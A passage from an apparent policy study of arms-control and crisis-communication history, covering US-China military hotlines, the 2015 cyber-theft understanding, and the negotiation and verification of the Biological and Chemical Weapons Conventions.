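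In the balloon episode of February 2023, by contrast, China openly refused to talk. Hours after an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry said that using force had not created the "due atmosphere" for a conversation, as Mo (2023) reported in *China rejects US call for phone talks*.

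Chinese scholars give two main reasons for this reluctance, according to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. First, a reliable way to calm incidents might encourage the United States to send aircraft and ships closer to China. Second, officers hesitate to begin a discussion with Americans unless political leaders have authorised it. Refusing a call can also be a deliberate way to show resolve and put pressure on the caller.

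China's fear that safety rules would license surveillance is hard to resolve through negotiation. The Soviet and American navies both operated around the world and wanted to continue, so each could accept rules that made the other's presence safer. China, by contrast, wants American surveillance near its coast to stop. In June 2023 Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and jets to stay away, and asked, "What's the point of going there?", according to PBS's *China defends its actions in warship incident*. The Chinese and American defence ministries had agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, but a few days before Li spoke, the Americans had complained that a Chinese fighter flew directly in front of a reconnaissance plane's nose.

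The need for approval from above is more a matter of organisation, and China can change it when it wants to. Chinese and Indian troops have at least six hotlines along their disputed border, which battalion and brigade commanders can use immediately. But China has also cancelled meetings with the American military in protest. It called off the maritime consultations after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and the two sides resumed them only in April 2024. The Americans were similarly tempted to cancel a meeting in Moscow in 1980, but they attended it.

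### The 2015 understanding on cyber theft

By 2014, hackers working for China's government had been stealing designs and business plans from American companies for years. That May, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies that included Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015, President Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. Late that August, weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

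Xi responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington in September. Over several days Meng met the Secretary of Homeland Security, the director of the FBI and Obama's national security adviser. He supervised China's police and civilian intelligence service, so he understood the subject and could speak for Xi. But he did not command the military, which had done much of the hacking.

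On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft, discovered that year, of personal records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office.

The two governments also created a ministerial dialogue, led on the American side by the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. It was to meet twice a year to review how each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. Officials could use a hotline when a request got stuck. The ministers or their representatives had met three times by the end of 2016, and their staffs rehearsed responses in a tabletop exercise in April 2016. Little public evidence shows how much officials used the hotline in real cases.

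In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun around a year before Obama and Xi's announcement. The criminal charges may have started it. Xi was also reorganising the military and cracking down on corruption, which probably curbed officers who hacked for private profit. More skilful hacking would also have lowered FireEye's count, because the company could count only the intrusions it detected. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and pharmaceutical firms from the day after the announcement.

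By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was accusing China of going well beyond the bounds of the understanding, although he agreed the number of attacks had dropped sharply at first. The following month the United States charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's civilian intelligence service, and said the hacking violated the promise. China denied it. By then the Trump administration had replaced the dialogue with a new one, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

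The understanding probably helped keep theft down for a year or two. The threat of sanctions seems to have done more than the hotline, since Meng came to Washington only when sanctions looked likely. That incentive weakened once the two countries were in a trade war and China faced penalties anyway.

### What makes a line work

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures for the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Experience with older channels supports all three recommendations and suggests that the new channel also needs difficult drills and officers with permission to answer.

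Each side needs a named office with someone on duty at all hours. The Pentagon has had one for the Moscow hotline since 1963, but Prueher could find nobody in Beijing on a Sunday morning. The duty officer also needs a single line of reporting from the scene, because five conflicting accounts from Hainan would have slowed even a government eager to talk.

An agreement should define an incident by what both sides can observe, such as an aircraft making a mock attack on a ship. The 2015 promise depended on why someone had stolen a file and which company received it, and a victim can seldom prove either. The definition also has to cover everyone who might cause an incident, or governments can use fishing boats to harass the other side.

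Regular drills are necessary, but simple test calls prove little. Sedney's Chinese counterparts passed every test and still had nothing to say in a crisis. A more useful drill would require the officers on duty to give a substantive answer to an awkward question, with incomplete facts and a time limit.

Griffiths recommends that governments delegate enough authority for military professionals to deal directly with each other on technical matters. No government would let a duty officer admit fault or offer compensation, but leaders can authorise one in advance to confirm that a message has arrived, report whether people are safe, share the known facts and say when a fuller reply will come. In 2001, that would have given the Americans most of what they wanted on the first day. It would not have helped in 2023, when China's leaders had decided not to talk. An agreement could at least require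 a written acknowledgement and a review meeting within a fixed number of days, and state that neither side may suspend them in protest.

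## The Biological Weapons Convention: a quick treaty and a failed verification protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, and American and Soviet negotiators agreed on its text in about four months. Its members have spent much of the time since 1991 trying, without success, to add a way to check compliance. Both efforts took place in Geneva and depended on consensus.

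### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet reversal

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and for decades afterwards diplomats treated the two together. According to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. It gave the Geneva disarmament committee a full draft in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty and warned that banning biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them as a deterrent. Those states would want reliable checks before giving them up.

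The United States had not yet decided what to do with its own biological weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review that spring, and he told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it combined a chemical warfare programme with biological research. The Pentagon's contribution was late. Charles Yost, the US ambassador to the United Nations, complained that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled, according to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological warfare, limited American work to defensive research and endorsed the aims of the British draft. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

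On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons and presented a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. The *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written that day, says that Moscow apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. A letter sent a week later from the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) reports the Eastern governments' public explanation, which was that the West refused to ban chemical weapons and a partial agreement was better than none. Both explanations come from outside the Soviet government, and neither accounts for later Soviet conduct.

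ACDA, the State Department and the Pentagon jointly worked out the instructions for the American delegate, James Leonard. On 5 August he and Alexei Roshchin, still the Soviet delegate, submitted separate but identical drafts. The UN General Assembly endorsed the convention in December by 110 votes to none, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the convention. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China took no part in the negotiations and called the result a "sham". The convention entered into force in March 1975.

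The talks went quickly because the United States had already given up what the treaty would prohibit. Kissinger told Nixon in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1971) that it was in the American interest to bind other countries to a policy the United States had adopted on its own.

### What the treaty left out

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. They had nine months after the convention took effect to destroy what they had or divert it to peaceful use.

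The ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the convention contains no list of permitted agents or amounts. This wording remains useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But the convention has no test for whether a purpose is peaceful, so a government can describe almost any work as defensive.

The convention did not create inspectors or an organisation. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. According to Kissinger's memorandum, every American agency accepted this arrangement. They thought on-site checks could not work without being extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union. They also doubted that biological weapons were useful, so a complaints procedure seemed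 adequate.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet military considered biological weapons useful. In the early 1970s the government added to the military's existing laboratories by setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. Other estimates are lower but still in the tens of thousands. The programme was much larger than anything the United States had closed down, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents.

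In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States raised the matter with Moscow but never filed a formal complaint with the Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive work at Sverdlovsk.

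That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's sites. American and British teams went to civilian institutes in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in the United States and Britain, including current and former plants of the drug company Pfizer. Visits to military sites were supposed to follow, but the three governments could not agree on the rules. The process died out in the mid-1990s without Western inspectors entering Russia's main military biological laboratories. Russia kept its most suspicious sites closed even though the forum was small and had a top-level mandate.

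### A mandate with something for everyone

After a 1986 decision, the convention's members began exchanging information each year on their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories. In 1991 many of them wanted to negotiate on verification, but the United States agreed only to a technical study by government experts. According to the Arms Control Association, the 1994 conference accepted the study's conclusion that some measures would strengthen the convention. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thought the study was vague and inconclusive.

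President Clinton's administration also doubted that anyone could verify the ban. But it thought more openness would deter cheating, and in 1994 it supported negotiations on a protocol, a binding supplement to the convention. The Ad Hoc Group, which any member of the convention could join, began negotiating the protocol in 1995.

Members had to agree on the group's mandate by consensus, so each bloc got its subject included. Western states wanted measures on compliance, Russia demanded work on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries demanded work on Article X, which promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that this bargain made failure almost certain. He had an interest in defending his own government, but he supports much of his account with the group's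 working papers.

| Who | Wanted | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Broad declarations, random visits, a strong power to investigate and a large organisation | A much weaker version |
| US agencies | Divided: some wanted the European model, others few declarations and a small organisation | Visits meant to prove that declarations were accurate |
| American drug industry | Declarations, and investigations only where a state made an accusation | Random or routine visits |
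| Russia | Definitions and permitted quantities | Investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks |
| Iran, India, Pakistan and China | Binding international rules on exports | Investigations without prior consultation |

Russia proposed amounts of dangerous germs below which a laboratory would count as complying. Such limits make sense for plutonium but not for bacteria, which multiply. Slides on biological inspections published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, give the weight of one *E. coli* bacterium as about a trillionth of a gram and its doubling time as 15 minutes. At that rate, a single cell would multiply into about a gram of bacteria in ten hours (40 doublings) if nothing limited its growth. A state could therefore keep its stocks under the limit and still produce a weapon within days of deciding to. Russia also wanted an exhaustive list of agents, which would have removed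 the main strength of the 1972 wording. A Canadian delegate asked whether unclear definitions were the reason the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

The dispute over exports concerned the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate their controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Developing countries thought these controls breached Article X. Iran, India, Pakistan and China proposed to abolish the group and let a panel of experts overrule a government that refused an export. Ward objected that the refusing government would have to show that the buyer was violating the convention, and so reveal its intelligence sources. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement also proposed that visits to give technical help should take priority over random visits, which might have left no random visits in a busy year.

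### Companies and their freezers

Drug companies use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. Their American trade association, PhRMA, feared that inspections would expose trade secrets and unfairly damage companies' reputations, according to *Industry's Role, Concerns and Interests*. Even the layout of a production line can be a secret, because it may reveal how a company makes a product more cheaply than its rivals. Seachrist reported in the trade newspaper BioWorld that industry representatives also considered random visits useless for catching violators.

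That argument has some force. A visitor cannot tell what is in a vial by looking, and a company has good commercial reasons not to let anyone take a sample. But industry did accept investigations at sites that another government had accused of a violation, which are far more intrusive than routine visits. The Washington research institute CSIS (2004) later recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to design trial inspections, which suggests that companies would have helped work out practical rules if someone had involved them properly.

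### The chairman's text and the American rejection

By 2001 the draft protocol was 343 pages long, with many brackets marking wording that members had not agreed on. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 218-page compromise text. Chairmen had finished the chemical weapons treaty and the nuclear test ban the same way.

This time the reaction was much worse. Russia complained about the definitions, and Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. On 4 May a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old draft. Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the new Bush administration said nothing in public for three months while it reviewed its policy.

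The group met again in late July. On the 25th the Indian ambassador expressed confidence that it would conclude a protocol, in the *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (2001). The same day the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave these reasons:

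- The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for anyone to keep a complete list.
- Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost arbitrary selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.
- Visits could expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack, and competitors could exploit them to make false accusations.
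- Some members were trying to weaken export controls.
- The text did not meet conditions that the administration needed for Senate approval.

Mahley added that American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information, which left the other delegations nothing to negotiate about. The agencies had given Nixon a similar assessment thirty years earlier.

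The European Union and eleven associated states did not agree that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, according to the Acronym Institute. Some Americans also disagreed, including a witness at a House hearing on 10 July. The witness acknowledged the protocol's imperfections but said that completing it would improve American security, according to an official summary published with *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). The talks ended that summer.

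### Consensus, biology or the capitals

The consensus rule damaged the talks at the start by letting Russia and the non-aligned states add subjects to the mandate and then hold up everything else until they were satisfied. Without it, a majority could probably have adopted something like Tóth's text, as the General Assembly did with the test ban in 1996. But majority voting could not have opened the sites that worried people, because a protocol without the United States, Russia, China and Iran would have sent inspectors mainly to European vaccine plants. The visits agreed in 1992 also failed, though they involved only three governments, with no non-aligned bloc or quarrel over trade.

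The nature of biology is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. A few kilograms of a biological agent could harm thousands of people, and Ward notes that equipment in a single room could produce it. No inspectorate could be sure of finding that room. But a protocol could have been useful without catching everything. Regular visits and a right to investigate outbreaks would have made it much harder to hide a programme as large as the Soviet one, which had tens of thousands of workers and whole factories. The nature of biology also doesn't explain why Russia objected to investigating outbreaks.

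Governments' positions probably mattered most. Russia appeared to be protecting military work, although the evidence for this comes mainly from American officials. The United States had led earlier arms control talks, but according to Ward its agencies fought each other over the protocol from 1995 to 2000, and their divisions also split the Western states. Nixon had imposed a position in 1969, but this time no president did so until the Bush administration rejected the protocol. Ward maintains that the talks would have failed anyway, and the statements of April and May 2001 support him. But after the American rejection, the other opponents no longer had to defend their own demands, so nobody knows how many of those demands were final.

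The biological and political obstacles to inspections are hard to separate. Because inspections promised only modest security, few governments had a strong reason to overrule the ministries and companies that stood to lose from them. In 1971 negotiators avoided the problem by leaving inspections out. The resulting treaty now has 189 states parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, but the Soviet Union, one of its main drafters, violated it on an enormous scale.

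### The working group since 2022

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification. The group's aims are more modest than those of the Ad Hoc Group. It is trying to create one mechanism to review new science and another to promote cooperation under Article X. On verification, it is mostly deciding what future discussions should cover. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

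The United States has been difficult too. In August 2026 it questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. It also opposed letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, help fund the cooperation mechanism. Every other delegation that spoke on the issue supported letting them contribute.

By the end of that session, members had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but no paragraph is binding until everyone accepts the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process could implode. The last planned session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to last five days. In a message to the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that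 artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A review conference in 2027 will decide what to do with the group's report.

The convention's only permanent staff work in an Implementation Support Unit, which members created in 2006. The unit has four posts, up from three before the 2022 conference. It organises meetings and collects members' yearly declarations but has no power to inspect anything.

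Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. One candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which could provide a basis for investigating alleged use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of Article X, so moving there might avoid the argument over trade and development. But Russia and Iran are also parties to that treaty, and it does not prohibit making biological weapons.

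## The Chemical Weapons Convention: Geneva talks, a US-Soviet track and industry

After biological weapons were given a separate treaty, governments in Geneva argued about chemical weapons for another twenty years. The same forum, under the same consensus rule, produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 130 states signed in January 1993. But this treaty makes governments destroy their stocks on a timetable and lets international inspectors into private factories. Policy changes in Moscow and Washington made it possible, and the forum's main contribution was to have a detailed draft ready when they came.

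### The rolling text

The Geneva committee put chemical weapons on its agenda in 1968 but had no group working only on them until March 1980. Western governments insisted on stricter checks than for biological weapons, which quickly added to the list of issues, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide Thomas Bernauer wrote in 1989, during the talks. In 1984 the conference told the group to work out the whole treaty "except for its final drafting". Most members later wanted to drop those words because they suggested a lack of commitment, but the United States refused and gave no public reason.

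From 1984 the negotiators kept a single draft, called the rolling text, and updated it at the end of every session. A new provision often began as an informal paper in a working group. If delegations agreed it was worth pursuing, it went into an appendix as a basis for further work, and later into the draft treaty. Square brackets marked words that at least one delegation opposed, and footnotes recorded reservations. The text bound nobody, so governments could accept a paragraph before they knew how the rest would turn out. The group could continue only if members kept renewing it, which they did for these talks but later failed to do for the talks on nuclear material.

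Twenty-eight countries from outside the forty-member conference also attended the talks as observers in 1989, and most of them joined the working groups. But any member could veto an outsider's participation. An Arab member blocked Israel's request to join the chemical weapons committee that year, and Iraq got in only after Iran stopped objecting.

### Inspections without a right of refusal

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Its most radical proposal was the challenge inspection, in which a state that suspected another of a violation could demand an inspection of a site there, and the other state would have no right to refuse. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, according to FAS, but the negotiators used it as the basis of the rolling text.

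Some American officials may not have wanted the Soviets to agree. They had championed the inspection demands "in full confidence that they would be refused", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987). In February 1984 the Soviets had already agreed that inspectors could watch the destruction of weapons continuously. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, they accepted the other main American demands within two and a half years:

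- In January 1986 they accepted inspectors at weapons factories, to see that governments eliminated them.
- In November 1986 they accepted inspections of the civilian chemical industry.
- In February 1987 they agreed to declare the location and contents of all their stocks as soon as the treaty took effect.
- In August 1987 they accepted challenge inspections at short notice, with no right of refusal.

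Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze announced the last of these concessions to the conference. The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* reported that he presented it as part of a wider arms control policy, which included an offer to destroy all Soviet and American medium-range nuclear missiles. The two governments were negotiating about those missiles elsewhere, so the Geneva forum probably did not cause the change. But it had a written proposal under discussion that Shevardnadze could accept.

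His acceptance embarrassed Washington. Military and intelligence officials now had to consider that foreign inspectors might demand to enter secret American sites unrelated to chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists asked whether the United States could accept a "yes" to its own proposal or would backpedal. The United States partly accepted and partly backpedaled, as the final treaty gives an inspected state considerable protection.

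### What the two superpowers settled between themselves

On 23 September 1989 Shevardnadze and Secretary of State James Baker signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on exchanging data and trying out inspections. In the first phase each side gave general figures on its chemical weapons and received visitors at sites it had chosen. In the second, each would hand over detailed figures and inspect five sites it picked from the other's list. The United States had wanted such an agreement since 1984, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996).

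By the end of the first phase in February 1991, Soviet visitors had seen American storage depots, former weapons plants and two working commercial factories, one of them DuPont's large Chambers Works in New Jersey. ACDA ran the American side. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) used the experience to estimate how many staff an international inspectorate would need. The two governments did not exchange detailed data until 1994, too late to influence the treaty. The exchange also missed the Novichoks, a new family of nerve agents. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed that his colleagues in Moscow had secretly gone on developing them.

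In June 1990, President Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. They planned to start destroying weapons without waiting for the global treaty. The agreement left open what would happen to the remaining stocks. In 1989, Bush had offered to destroy 98 percent of American stocks within eight years of a treaty, but the rest only after every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. Other countries could reasonably see this condition as a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with powerful states keeping weapons that everyone else gave up.

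Bush dropped the condition in May 1991. He promised unconditionally to destroy all American stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and to give up the right to use chemical weapons even in retaliation. In return, he wanted members to refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with countries that stayed out. In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) gave the recent war with Iraq as his reason. Iraq had used mustard and nerve gas against Iran during the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Other members of the Geneva conference had asked for a treaty without exceptions for years, but only the American president could drop the American condition.

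### The chemical industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make ordinary products, so the treaty had to reach private companies. In September 1989 Australia brought together governments and manufacturers from 66 countries in Canberra, though Libya and Syria stayed away. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that companies responsible for about 95 percent of the world's chemical production pledged to support a ban. Participants from developing countries, which feared that a ban would hold back their economies, were the last to agree.

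A pledge is easy to make, and American companies had reputations to repair after the Agent Orange lawsuits and the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. But companies also let inspectors into their plants. West Germany held a trial inspection on 9 February 1989 at a factory that made one of the chemicals the treaty would control, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). The United States held its own at a private plant later that month. Governments wanted to learn how inspectors could work without seriously disrupting production. By mid-1991 they had carried out more than 40 trials at civilian and military sites, by Ross and colleagues' count.

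Concern about trade secrets influenced even the treaty's wording. A "plant site" is a whole factory complex, and a "plant" is one production unit inside it. Companies declare their activities by site, so they need not list every unit that makes ordinary chemicals. Inspections focus on the relevant plants, so a company can keep inspectors away from unrelated production lines. The choice between the two words led to "most intractable negotiating problems", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the committee's chairman wrote to defend his final draft. A separate annex requires the inspectorate to protect confidential information.

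These arrangements seem to have worked. The Australian foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* reported that inspectors there had fulfilled their mandate while companies kept their secrets. The ministry was not a neutral judge, but American drug companies had predicted much worse from the biological protocol. Governments involved the chemical industry while they could still change the convention's text, whereas CSIS organised trial inspections with drug industry experts only after the biological protocol had failed.

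### Australia's draft and the chairman's package

By early 1992 about a fifth of the rolling text was still in brackets or footnotes. Delegations had been discussing each dispute separately, and none wanted to concede a point without knowing what it would gain on others. On 19 March the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft treaty. It kept all the agreed wording, proposed a compromise on every open question and left some procedures for a preparatory commission to settle after signature. Twenty-three members praised it in the conference. Evans also suggested that the committee's chairman, the German diplomat Adolf von Wagner, use it to write a complete text of his own.

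McCormack says in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that the talks would not have finished in 1992 without this initiative. He was a legal adviser to the small team behind it, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. His claim is plausible, but Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, also applied strong pressure. In June they told their negotiators to finish by the end of August (White House, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1992).

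Von Wagner released his draft on 22 June. The table gives his solutions to some of the hardest disputes.

| Dispute | What delegations wanted | Von Wagner's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare for a challenge inspection | From a few hours to six months | Normally up to 48 hours, exceptionally up to 120 |
| Power to stop one | No such power, or a two-thirds vote before any inspection | Three-quarters of an executive council can stop it within 12 hours |
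| Russian stocks | Destruction within ten years, which Russia said it could not guarantee | Ten years, with a slower start and a possible extension |
| Tear gas | Freedom for police to use it, but no new class of battlefield weapons | Legal for police, banned as a method of warfare |
| Ordinary chemical plants | Wide inspections, or none beyond listed chemicals | Wide declarations at once, inspections from the fourth year |
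| Export controls between members | Abolition, or each state's right to keep them | No restrictions inconsistent with the treaty's purpose |

The draft set fairly clear rules on tear gas and the Russian deadline, but it mostly postponed the argument over exports, because members could still disagree about which restrictions were consistent with the treaty's purpose. Developing countries objected especially to the Australia Group's controls. Von Wagner hoped inspections would build enough confidence to make such controls unnecessary.

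The United States accepted the draft on 23 July, and von Wagner offered a few more changes on 7 August to satisfy the remaining critics. No member blocked the result, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it without a vote that November.

### How the treaty applies to one factory

Under the convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and in an amount that suits that purpose. The ban therefore covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, calls this definition one of the negotiators' key achievements. The biological treaty has a similar definition, but the chemical one adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go.

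| Category | Example | Declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with few other uses | Sarin | Nearly any amount; no country may hold more than 1 tonne | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: mainly ingredients of weapons | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year for most | 10 tonnes a year for most |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large civilian uses | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
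| Other organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes a year per site, or 30 at a plant if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

Suppose a factory makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The chemical is a solvent in ink and an ingredient of mustard gas, so FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned ballpoint pen makers that the treaty might affect them. The company reports its output to a government office, which sends the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. The company also reports how much it expects to make in the year ahead.

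Because 40 tonnes is above the threshold for inspection, an OPCW team makes a first visit to learn how the plant works. The OPCW and the government then normally agree on which areas and records later teams may see. Those teams give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the company's records with what is in its tanks, look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and can ask the staff to take samples. If the company made 40 tonnes and sold 34, it should have 6 left. If the team finds only 4, the managers have to explain the missing 2 tonnes, perhaps with records of a spoiled batch they destroyed.

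If they cannot, the inspectors report the gap and the OPCW asks the government about it. Any other member can also demand a challenge inspection, at this factory or elsewhere in the country. Stopping the inspection takes 31 votes on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, so a suspected state cannot block it alone, though it could under Geneva's consensus rule. The government can still cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a chemical weapon.

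### Results since 1997

The convention entered into force in April 1997 and had 193 members by 2025. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. The OPCW had about 420 staff and a budget of 67.8 million euros in 2017, according to IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The unit that serves the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff.

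Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks, according to the Australian safeguards office's *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. The original deadline was 2007, and the latest permitted extension ended in 2012. Von Wagner had added the extension mainly for Russia's sake, but it was too short for the United States as well. Both countries still kept destroying weapons under inspection until their declared stocks were gone. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this is a deep agreement because it made governments do something expensive that many of them would not otherwise have done.

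Syria has been the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013 under an American-Russian plan, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But its declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. At first the OPCW could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A joint investigation with the United Nations named those responsible, but it ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

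In June 2018, OPCW members then voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to have the organisation's own staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. They could do this because the convention, though negotiated by consensus, lets members decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither decision stopped Russia from protecting the Syrian government, which fell in December 2024.

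Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok agents against a former spy in England in 2018 and an opposition leader in 2020, which Russia denies. The agents were already illegal under the convention's general definition of chemical weapons, although no schedule listed them, and members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench near the front line contained tear gas, but it did not say who had used it.

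No member has requested a challenge inspection. Von Wagner had expected routine inspections to make most challenge inspections unnecessary, but there have been many serious accusations since. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection might still deter some cheating, but probably less with each year that nobody requests one.

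### Chemical and biological weapons compared

Negotiators wrote the chemical and biological weapons treaties in the same Geneva body under the same rule, so neither the forum nor the rule can explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The United States valued chemical weapons more than biological ones and feared Soviet stocks, so it demanded much more than a complaints procedure before giving up its own chemical weapons.

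Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and inspectors can check whether any is missing, but measuring quantities is of little use with bacteria because they multiply. This difference came up in 1992, when some negotiators wanted botulinum toxin on Schedule 2 because the biological treaty had no inspections. Von Wagner left it off, according to the Conference on Disarmament's note, and kept two other toxins on Schedule 1. But ease of inspection does not by itself explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind between 1984 and 1987, since chemicals became no easier to inspect in those years.

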